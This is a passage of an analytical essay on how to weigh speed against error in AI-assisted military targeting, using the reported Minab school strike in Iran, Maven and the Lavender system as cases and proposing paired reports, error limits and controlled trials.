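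The case that measurement was crowded out is stronger for the period after the lists went into use. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. The Post's sources said that reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. That would make it hard to trace a bad strike to either, though the practice began before the war. The New York Times found that the IDF routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. Commanders who accepted a 10 percent error rate in October 2023 would therefore have had little way of noticing if it rose to 20 percent.

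## What does the 2026 air campaign against Iran show?

The United States and Israel began a joint air war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, its main targeting platform, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. American forces hit targets very quickly. On the first morning, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

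### More than 1,000 targets in a day

O'Connor (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the one-month mark. That is about 430 a day over 30 days, or roughly 410 a day after the first day. Israel struck targets in Gaza at almost exactly the same rate in the first five weeks of its 2023 war. O'Connor lists Iran's supreme leader among the targets of a joint assault, so the totals may include some Israeli strikes.

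The monthly rate isn't obviously higher than in Iraq in 2003. The Air Force's 660 aimpoints a day in the Iraq campaign could amount to a similar number of targets, since one target can contain several aimpoints.

The first day is the better test of CSIS's claim of a tenfold gain. Ideally, one would compare it with the first days of the 1991 and 2003 wars on Iraq, counting targets the same way each time. A rough estimate is possible for 2003, when planned strikes averaged about 140 aimpoints a day. The first day in Iran was about 2.3 times as busy as the average day, and the same ratio in 2003 would give some 320 planned aimpoints on the first day. The gain since then is about threefold if every target had one aimpoint and about sixfold if every target had two. A tenfold gain would require more than three aimpoints per target, which is possible but is an assumption that favors Maven. A comparison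 with 1991 would need the same breakdown for that war.

Maven also may not have found many of these targets itself. The Minab site had been in American records for years, and the law professor Adil Haque noted that the intelligence on many targets in Iran was more than a decade old, according to Common Dreams. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, "suggested" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If the software mostly compiled that list from old records, it saved a great deal of work but did not discover 1,000 new targets.

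By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". Yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". So the number of targets struck was a poor measure of success, even in military terms.

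### How a school stayed on the target list

The American record for the Minab site was once accurate, because the building used to belong to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the part of Iran's military that has a naval base there. By 2016, satellite images showed a separate entrance to the school and a fence between it and the rest of the base, according to a CNN report summarised by Common Dreams. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

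An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says the official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record.

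Three sources told CNN that shortly before the war, senior military officials received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings out of "expediency", because they didn't want to significantly delay the target lists at the start of the war.

Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked intelligence agencies to vet them, an optional step that might still have caught the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

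EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the military's records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Work on the target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't do so for Minab. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to the staff cuts.

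None of these accounts describes a failure of computer vision. A test that checked Maven's recommendation against the database would have marked it correct.

### The strike and the death toll

The school began sending pupils home when news of the war arrived, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect them. Airwars (2026) gathered witness accounts of what followed. One teacher was in the yard with her preschool class at around 11:16 when the first missile hit the steps, and said the second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved a group of children to the prayer room for protection after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area too.

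The missiles seem to have gone where the planners aimed them. Amnesty International (2026) found that they hit the school directly and that the attack also hit 12 structures in the adjacent compound. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, rather than being hit by a stray missile or damaged by a blast next door.

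The highest death tolls came early or at second hand, and later counts nearly agree.

| Count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | 168 | At least 110 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN quoted them | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The early casualty figures were unreliable. The breakdown that Amnesty International quotes from the Iranian judiciary, 66 boys and 54 girls, adds up to 120 children rather than 110. CNN's version may have mistaken the total number of dead for the number of children. After further investigation, the prosecutor cut the toll from 168 to 156, which includes an unborn child. Relatives and doctors could identify many of the victims only through DNA tests.

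Airwars identified by name all 157 people in its minimum count, and it requires independent sources before adding a name from a government list. This is unusually good evidence of harm for a wartime strike, and it came mostly from families, local journalists and outside researchers. As of June, the American government had not officially admitted harming any civilians at Minab and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an IRGC base.

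The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It said the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The US government rejected these findings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument is persuasive if the warnings reached commanders as CNN's sources describe, because checking a fixed building again in satellite images is one of the most feasible precautions.

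### The review that nobody ordered

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had hit the school site. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two phases of battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible.

However, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third phase. In this phase, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources said commanders would almost always order it right after a strike of this importance.

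A US official told CNN that a separate Pentagon investigation was meant to replace the third phase and that the two couldn't run together. The official said the case needed investigators from outside Central Command who had no ties to any agency involved in the strike. One of CNN's sources disagreed, saying that "both could have happened at the same time".

The official's concern about independence is reasonable, because the DIA oversees the database that held the wrong record and would have been reviewing its own mistake. But Central Command "locked down" what the separate investigation learned from interviews and let only a handful of officers see it, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. If other records in the database were just as old, those commanders could have repeated the error without knowing how it had happened.

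The investigator, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress quoted in Egypt Independent's reprint of the CNN story. The official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. Five days later, Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and the Pentagon would publish the results when the time came, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November, according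 to O'Connor.

### Where the reported findings come from

Since September, many articles have reported that investigators blamed outdated intelligence and overreliance on AI, and some also list staff cuts. Crust News, EconoTimes and Erfan all took these findings from Bloomberg, whose sources were people involved in the unpublished review, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence.

Some retellings also claim more than Bloomberg reported. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, but the Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the incident was still under investigation. EconoTimes is more careful, noting that Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that the software ordered the attack.

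Even the story of the 2019 note may come from a single news outlet. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times but says that the DIA gave its response to Bloomberg, so the newspaper may have been reprinting a Bloomberg article. CNN's account of the bypassed warnings and The New York Times's (2026) March report of outdated targeting data both appear to be separate reporting. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the American role with its own sources and reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

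### Old data or too little time?

Some people think humans made this mistake and AI had little to do with it. Officials told The New York Times in March that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign took the same view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it. David Petraeus, a retired Army general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

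The history of the record supports this view, because the record was wrong years before the war and staff failed to correct it in several reviews done under much less pressure. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. A slower campaign might therefore have hit the same school. Deadly errors also happen with essentially no AI involved, as in the USS Vincennes disaster, which killed 290 people.

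But human error in the database doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake before the attack. Any large database contains old entries, and checking exists partly to find them. Shanahan himself said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

The other view is that commanders used the old data too fast. If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that the list needed checking and chose not to take the time. How much time they saved depends on how many analysts were available. If a fresh look at one site takes 30 minutes, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in ten hours. Central Command may not have had 50 qualified people to spare, and the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February. Still, because the building couldn't move, commanders could have left it off the first day's list until somebody had looked at a recent picture, with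 little military disadvantage.

Their deadline created this pressure, not Maven, but the software could have made the consequences worse in two ways. It let a command produce a very long list in minutes, so a shortage of staff no longer limited how many unchecked sites the list could include. It also seems to have led some people to think it had checked the intelligence. In most experiments on automation bias, participants accept a machine's wrong advice. Staff at Central Command instead reportedly took the absence of a warning as reassurance, although Maven may not have been checking for the problem.

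Larry Lewis, the researcher who has proposed uses of AI to protect civilians, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI simply copies the military's current tasks, he said, "it can speed up that type of error". He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that, according to Erfan, rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The new feature doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned, but it does suggest that the check was technically possible. Some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person, a check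 that might well have saved the children at Minab.

The available evidence suggests that the strike would not have happened without both old data and haste. Haste was the more serious failure, because commanders had a chance to correct the data but reportedly bypassed the warnings. The case is also the closest the American record comes to direct evidence of crowding out, since officers did less about a known source of error in order to deliver target lists on time. This evidence rests on two anonymous sources, though, and a wartime deadline isn't the same as a productivity target. Nobody has reported that these commanders expected to be judged on the number of targets they supplied.

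The military probably holds records that could settle much of this.

| Record | What would point to old data alone | What would point to haste |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting requests | Agencies vetted the site and still passed it | Nobody requested vetting because of the deadline |
| The warnings and replies | General complaints about the database | An offer to check particular sites, refused to save time |
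| Maven's activity logs | Analysts opened recent images and missed the school | Analysts approved the site without opening any |
| Earlier, slower target lists | Old records slipped through just as often | Staff usually caught them |

The last row matters most for judging the effect of speed, because the other three concern a single site. If slower checks had removed most outdated sites from earlier lists, rushing this one was probably decisive.

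### Why one strike gives no error rate

The Minab strike became famous because it killed so many children. A missile that mistakenly hit an abandoned IRGC warehouse, or a house with one family in it, might never have prompted an investigation. Public evidence can't rule out a misidentification rate of 0.1 percent, which would mean 13 mistakes among the 13,000 targets, or of 1 percent, which would mean 130.

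Even if investigators had examined all 1,000 targets struck on the first day and found that the school was the only error, the underlying error rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. This range is also valid only if errors are unrelated, which is doubtful here. Many targets came from the same ageing database, so one outdated record makes it more likely that there were others.

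Wider counts of civilian harm measure different things. According to an Airwars (2026) record of another incident, the New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran. Cooper said that the 38 cases other than Minab "did not have a US munition nexus at all". His denial does not rule out Israeli weapons as the cause. Damage to a school also does not prove that anyone mistook it for something else, because an attack on a correctly identified target next door can damage it.

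The UN mission attributed a second deadly strike on 28 February to the United States. It found that missiles had scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in the town of Lamerd, killing 22 civilians. Central Command denies responsibility. The mission counted at least 178 dead in Lamerd and Minab, but these were only two of the campaign's thousands of strikes. Calculating a rate of harm for the American campaign would require separate American and Israeli figures for both civilian deaths and targets, and none of these counts includes them.

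## How can speed and error be weighed together?

When commanders choose how fast a targeting cell works, they also choose how many mistakes to accept, whether or not anyone counts them. One officer estimated that a person could sign off on 30 targets an hour without Maven and 80 with it, but nobody has published an error rate for either speed. As an invented example, suppose that 5 percent of sign-offs are wrong at 30 an hour and 10 percent at 80.

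| | 30 an hour | 80 an hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right targets | 28.5 | 72 | 43.5 |
| Wrong targets | 1.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Share wrong | 5 percent | 10 percent | 13 percent |

An evaluator could report speed and error side by side, combine them in a weighted score, or set a limit on error and let the cell work as fast as it can within that limit.

### A paired report

A paired report gives an error figure with every speed figure. For example, it would report "80 targets an hour, 8 of them wrong" instead of "80 targets an hour". None of the published speed claims about Maven meets this rule, but the Air Force's experiments with planning software show that a military can publish both figures.

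The choice of error figure affects how the result looks. At the faster speed, the error rate doubles, but the number of wrong targets per hour rises more than fivefold. The rate indicates how far to trust a single sign-off, while the number is a better guide to the total damage. The most useful figure for deciding whether to speed up is the error rate among the extra targets, shown in the last column. The faster speed produces 50 extra targets each hour, and 13 percent of them are wrong, compared with an average of 10 percent for all targets at that speed.

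The speed and error figures also have to come from the same work. A commander would learn very little from a cell's speed in the field paired with a model's accuracy on test images.

A paired report shows readers how much error comes with each speed, but they still have to decide which speed is better.

### A weighted score

A weighted score does give an answer, provided somebody first decides how bad a wrong target is. If one wrong target cancels out *w* right ones, then:

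score = right targets − *w* × wrong targets

| One wrong target cancels out | Score at 30 an hour | Score at 80 an hour | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right target | 27 | 64 | 80 an hour |
| 5 right targets | 21 | 32 | 80 an hour |
| 10 right targets | 13.5 | −8 | 30 an hour |
| 20 right targets | −1.5 | −88 | Neither |

The two speeds score the same when *w*, the number of right targets needed to offset one wrong one, is 43.5 divided by 6.5, or about 6.7. The faster speed scores higher only when *w* is below that. If *w* is above 19, the cell would score higher by approving no targets.

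Doctors already use a score of this kind. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) recommend net benefit, which subtracts weighted false alarms from correct detections. The weight depends on how certain a doctor would want to be before acting. If *t* is the lowest probability of disease that justifies treatment, the weight is *t*/(1 − *t*).

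The same link applies to targets. A weight of 6.7 corresponds to a threshold of 87 percent, which is also the share of the 50 extra targets that are correct. So a commander who prefers the faster speed is in effect willing to accept targets that are only 87 percent certain. Many people would find it easier to judge whether 87 percent is certain enough than to say how many destroyed launchers make up for one bombed house.

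Experts disagree widely about such weights, even in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues describe software that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians in different countries thought advanced surgery became worthwhile at probabilities ranging from 5 to 40 percent, which implies a nearly thirteenfold difference in how heavily they weighted an unnecessary operation. The disagreement didn't matter much there, because using the software beat operating on everyone or on no one across the whole range. But in the targeting example, people who set *w* at 3 and at 30 would make opposite choices. An evaluator should therefore publish the break-even weight, or scores for a range of weights, rather than a single score.

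### A limit on error

Under a 5 percent limit, the cell in the example would have to stay at 30 an hour. If the error rate rose steadily between the two speeds, a 7 percent limit would allow 50 an hour, of which 3.5 would be wrong.

The Neyman–Pearson approach in statistics keeps one kind of error below a fixed limit and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for sorting things into groups of unequal size, notes that weighting errors by seriousness requires someone to know how serious each kind is and doesn't directly control how often it happens. In theory, a fixed limit avoids both problems.

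A cell that approves more targets could stay within the limit on its error rate and still make more mistakes. To keep wrong targets at 1.5 an hour while approving 80 targets an hour, its error rate would have to fall below 2 percent. A military that cares about total harm therefore needs to limit the number of mistakes as well as the error rate.

A limit on the average error rate also does not protect each person on the list. A list of 90 certain targets and 10 that each have a 50 percent chance of being wrong would contain about 5 wrong targets in 100 and pass a 5 percent limit, even though nobody should bomb a building that is as likely to be the wrong target as the right one. Van Calster and colleagues make a related objection to rules such as "find at least 90 percent of cancers". Such a rule can imply very different levels of certainty for individual patients, depending on how common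 the disease is and how many false alarms the test produces.

A cell that meets an error limit in testing may still exceed it in use. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, studied cancer tests tuned to detect 95 percent of cases in the data used to build them. In simulations, they detected fewer than 95 percent of new cases on average, because the tuning had partly fitted chance patterns in the original data. Similarly, a cell that raised its speed until its test results showed exactly 5 percent error would probably exceed 5 percent in use. Commanders would have to aim for less than 5 percent error in testing, and decide whether the limit should hold on average or with high probability. Holding it with high probability requires a larger margin.

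There is some evidence that a strict limit can reduce harm in practice. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) compared civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan before and after officials began applying President Obama's near-certainty rule, and estimated that the rule prevented 12 deaths a month, or two per strike. Obama announced the rule in May 2013, but interviews with officials suggested that it had taken effect about two years earlier, and deaths fell sharply at around that time. Any other changes in the drone campaign then could also have contributed. The rule also required that the target pose a continuing imminent threat and that capture be infeasible, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from better identification.

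### When some mistakes are worse than others

All these calculations count each wrong target equally, whether it is an abandoned warehouse or a full school. If the school in Minab had been the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets in Iran, a paired report would have shown an error rate of 0.1 percent.

A weighted score can count some mistakes more heavily than others. Suppose that hitting an empty building cancels out one right target and hitting an occupied home cancels out 50. If one in ten wrong targets is an occupied home and the rest are empty buildings, the average wrong target cancels out 5.9 right ones, and the faster speed scores higher. If one in eight is an occupied home, the average is 7.1, and the slower speed scores higher. A small change in the mix of mistakes can therefore change the decision, and an evaluator would struggle to measure that mix precisely.

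Reporting and limiting the worst mistakes separately is probably simpler. They could be divided by type of target, as in a proposal by the law professor Geoffrey Corn described in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019). Corn would require the least evidence for attacks on obvious military targets such as enemy equipment, more for objects that civilians normally use, and still more for civilians suspected of taking part in the fighting. An evaluation could set an error limit for each group, so that correctly identifying many tanks couldn't make up for frequent mistakes about houses.

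### When a missed target is dangerous

Working more slowly can also lead to civilian deaths, because a launcher that the slower cell never reached may fire on a town. Suppose that every sign-off leads to a strike and that each wrong strike kills four civilians on average. The faster speed then kills 26 more civilians an hour. Counting only lives, it would still be the better choice if the 43.5 extra launchers it destroys each hour would otherwise have killed at least 0.6 people each on average. That is plausible for launchers about to fire at a city, but much less so if the targets are empty barracks.

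If the targets can wait, working faster only saves time. Suppose a list has 285 real targets that will still be there tomorrow. The slower cell needs ten hours to find them all and also approves 15 wrong ones. The faster cell needs about four hours and approves 32 wrong ones. Commanders would have to decide whether saving about six hours is worth 17 more mistakes, and for fixed buildings it usually wouldn't be.

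The law takes some account of these dangers. Schmitt and Schauss quote the British manual on the law of armed conflict, which says that the duty to treat people whose status is in doubt as civilians doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops. They argue that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and they express this as a formula: the value of the intended effect times the chance of achieving it should exceed the value of the harm from a misidentification times the chance of causing it.

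If destroying the right target always achieves the effect, and the weapon is equally likely to destroy a right or a wrong one, the formula reduces to:

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *H*/*V*

Here *p* is the probability that the identification is correct, *H* is the harm if it is wrong and *V* is the value of the effect. This is the same rule as the weighted score. If *H* is 6.7 times *V*, the attacker must be at least 87 percent certain. But if the suspected target is an enemy commander and *V* is ten times as large, the required certainty falls to 40 percent, and the formula would allow an attack on someone who is probably a civilian.

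Schmitt and Schauss warn readers not to apply their formula mechanically, and they accept that speculation can never justify an attack. But the 40 percent result is a good argument for a firmer minimum, such as one they describe from the law professor Adil Haque. In Haque's scheme, the evidence that someone is a lawful target must always clearly outweigh the evidence that they are a civilian. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises as the target becomes less important. A reasonable belief might be enough for an insurgent leader, while an attack on a minor administrator might require near certainty. The scheme would rule out attacks on people who are as likely to be civilians as lawful targets, which a limit on the average error can allow.

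### When later checks catch mistakes

Other steps sometimes come between one person's sign-off and a strike. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection in military doctrine as a process with several stages that narrow a pool of candidates. If later stages remove most of the wrong candidates, a higher error rate early on may do little harm.

If later checks catch 80 percent of wrong targets at both speeds and never reject a right one, wrong targets fall to 0.3 an hour at the slower speed and 1.6 at the faster one. The break-even weight rises from 6.7 to about 33, which makes the case for speed much stronger.

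But the later checkers would have to examine 80 targets an hour instead of 30. If no checkers are added and they catch only half the mistakes, 4 wrong targets an hour get through, more than 13 times as many as at the slower speed. The break-even weight then drops to about 12. An evaluation of a faster tool therefore has to cover the people who receive its output as well as the people who operate it.

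### Does counting misrepresent a legal judgement?

Some legal scholars distrust attempts to weigh speed and error together. Dorsey describes AI tools as the latest step in a longer trend of turning complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds and statistical models, which can push humanitarian concerns aside. Schmitt and Schauss recount a similar worry from the 1970s, when diplomats were drafting the rule against excessive civilian harm and some objected that it required comparing things with no common measure.

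The objection is strongest against a weighted score, which must put military gains and civilian lives on one scale. Raman and colleagues used dollars, valuing an estimated 320 avoided civilian deaths in Pakistan at $80 million to $260 million, or roughly $250,000 to $810,000 each. Such calculations normally start from what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves, so they tend to assign lower values to lives in poor countries. A targeting score built on them could permit more mistakes in a poor country than in a rich one, which seems plainly wrong.

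Neither a paired report nor a limit requires anyone to assign a value to a life. Both can also deal mostly with questions of fact. Whether a lorry was a missile launcher is a question of fact, even if nobody ever learns the answer, but no error rate can settle whether nine civilian deaths are excessive, because that is a matter of judgement.

An economist might reply that a limit implicitly weighs wrong targets against right ones. Anyone who forbids the faster speed in the example does act as if the harm of one wrong target outweighs the benefit of 6.7 right ones. But a commander who chooses a speed by instinct also makes an implicit trade-off, and refusing to count mistakes wouldn't keep numbers out of targeting, because it already uses speed figures.

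Dorsey's concern still applies to how people use an error figure. It was reasonable to measure Lavender's accuracy, but the IDF reportedly treated the 90 percent result as a reason to stop judging individual cases. Average accuracy can help a military decide whether and how fast to use a tool, but it can't establish that a particular person is a lawful target. The duty to verify applies to each attack, however high the average is.

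### Who should set the limit?

A cell's commander and the company that supplies its software should not decide how much error is acceptable, because their success depends on speed. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies set most of their own safety standards for language models, and that their tests of whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decision support.

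The Pentagon has used a related limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which was the number of civilian deaths planners could expect from a strike before they had to ask senior leaders for approval. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike in Hatra, Iraq, that violated a cut-off of zero. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) said that the number varied between regions "for political reasons". The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, and officials and campaigners later discussed whether to restore it or use something non-numerical, according to Defense Daily.

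The cut-off is worth copying in that exceeding it sent the decision to someone more senior, so staying below it didn't have to mean that a strike was acceptable. Its weakness was its reliance on forecasts. Research reported by Defense Daily found that the military had never calibrated its formal method for estimating civilian harm against real-world results. The researcher Larry Lewis, who had worked on a 2010 study that called for such a comparison, called for it again in 2018. Without it, a cut-off of zero meant only that planners expected no deaths. A limit on error would have the same flaw if nobody checked what the strikes had hit.

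Elected leaders are probably the right people to set the limit on error, with military and legal advice, because they answer for the war as a whole. They could allow more error at sea than in a city, but should have to explain any difference between regions. Congress could require a limit and see the results in secret. Publishing the limit would reveal less to an enemy than publishing a tool's actual error rate. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) finds that members of Congress have begun trying to regulate military AI but that their efforts leave important gaps in protecting civilians. Those civilians can't vote in American elections, which is one reason the law of war has to remain a minimum that no government can lower.

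### How each method could be gamed

A unit could make its error rate look lower in a paired report by counting every unresolved case as correct. If staff approve 80 targets, establish the truth about 40 and find 4 mistakes, the error rate among those 40 is 10 percent. Dividing the 4 mistakes by all 80 gives 5 percent. Reports should therefore list unresolved cases separately.

The easiest way to manipulate a weighted score is to inflate the number of correct targets. With a weight of 10 on each mistake, the faster cell scores −8. If it counts each correctly identified site as two targets but each mistake as one, its score rises to 64 without any change in what it attacks. Whoever chooses the weight can also pick one that favours a decision already made.

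A cell can meet a limit on its error rate by padding too. The faster cell makes 8 mistakes in 80 targets, or 10 percent, which exceeds a 5 percent limit. If it adds 80 tanks that nobody could mistake for anything else, it has 8 mistakes in 160 and complies. Commanders could also move doubtful targets into a category that the limit doesn't cover, such as urgent strikes in self-defence.

Under all three methods, a unit can appear to perform better by checking less thoroughly for mistakes. The Pentagon has cut the staff who investigate civilian harm, so its recorded error rate could fall even if its targeting got worse.

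## How could a trial measure speed, error and harm at once?

In an exercise, outsiders can set the test and know the answers in advance, so a targeting cell can't improve its score by overlooking its own mistakes. The organisers can then measure speed and error, and estimate harm by working out who would have died. The answers are much harder to obtain in a real war, so evaluators need other methods. Medicine offers a useful model, because researchers in Sweden have tested an AI tool for both how much work it saved and how much disease it missed.

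### A precedent from breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-ray. Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this method or to screening with AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk X-rays to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The software also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

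The researchers could measure the work saved immediately, but had to wait up to two years for their main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The workload and detection figures below come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

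| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44 percent lower | |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

The researchers decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers in the AI group up to 20 percent higher than the standard group's. The measured rate was 12 percent lower, with an uncertainty range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The tool therefore passed narrowly, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers. The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply only about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. A military trial would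 have the same difficulty measuring rare, grave mistakes precisely.

Radiologists with AI detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. The expert panel thinks finding them was still a benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The long wait for the interval cancer results was worthwhile, since anyone who had measured only workload and detections would have expected a much larger fall in missed disease.

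The researchers also checked safety partway through the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, detection had not declined and the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

The comparison with targeting fails in several ways. A missed cancer is usually found eventually, whereas a lorry destroyed by mistake may stay in an air force's records as a launcher forever. A false alarm in screening leads to another examination, but in targeting it can kill a family. Tumours don't try to deceive the software, as an enemy might, and the women being screened stand to benefit from it. AJMC (2026) adds that the trial covered one country and one screening round, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

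A targeting cell can use the time it saves to process more targets, which also affects how a military trial should work. The radiologists couldn't use the time they saved to screen more women, because the number of women was fixed.

### An exercise with known answers

Suppose an army puts 48 targeting cells of five people through four sessions each, two with the tool and two with their ordinary software. For each kind of software, one session has a fixed number of candidates and the other has a fixed time limit. In the fixed-number session, every cell gets 60 candidates and has all afternoon to examine them. In the fixed-time session, every cell is ordered to examine as many candidates as possible in two hours, from a queue that never runs out.

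A quarter of the cells start with each type of session, so practice and tiredness affect all four types about equally. No cell sees the same scene twice, and each scene appears equally often with and without the tool. All staff need proper training on both sets of software, or the trial will mostly measure unfamiliarity.

Average results per cell might look like this, with invented figures and with non-targets making up half of the candidates.

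| Session | Minutes taken | Candidates examined | Non-targets among them | Wrong nominations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, no tool | 120 | 60 | 30 | 3 (10 percent) |
| Fixed number, with tool | 80 | 60 | 30 | 2.1 (7 percent) |
| Fixed time, no tool | 120 | 60 | 30 | 3 (10 percent) |
| Fixed time, with tool | 120 | 160 | 80 | 12 (15 percent) |

In this example, the tool makes staff both faster and more accurate when the number of candidates is fixed. When they use it to process as many candidates as possible, their error rate more than doubles, from 7 to 15 percent. An evaluator who ran only the fixed-time sessions would blame the tool for errors caused by the faster pace, while one who ran only the fixed-number sessions would approve the tool without noticing the danger of using it at full speed.

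The US military already does part of this. In the Air Force's second DASH experiment, developers first watched crews work without machine help, and the final demonstrations compared crews with and without it on speed, quantity and quality. According to the Pentagon's account, an Air Force research unit also recorded the operators' workload. A targeting trial would mainly have to add a measure of civilian harm, which the account doesn't mention.

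### What the scenes should contain

Lewis and Ilachinski's account of how civilians come to harm is a good guide for choosing the trial's scenes, because it draws on real incidents. The strike on the school in Minab could be the basis for another scene.

| Scene | What the cell should do | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher under camouflage netting | Nominate it | Missing a real target |
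| A lorry carrying a long pipe | Reject it | Accepting a wrong label |
| A school in a former barracks that the database still calls military | Reject it and report the record | Trusting a stale record |
| An arms store next to a clinic | Nominate it with a warning about the clinic | Overlooking a protected building |
| A launcher that a family walks past a minute after the first image | Wait | Missing passing civilians |
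| A suspect's car that passes behind a building where a similar car is parked | Identify it again | Following the wrong vehicle |
| A building with a red crescent on the roof and soldiers loading rockets outside | Ask for legal advice | Treating the symbol as the whole answer |

The trial includes the red crescent scene because, as Lewis and Ilachinski point out, a site with a protected symbol may have lost its protection, or someone may be misusing the symbol to deter attacks.

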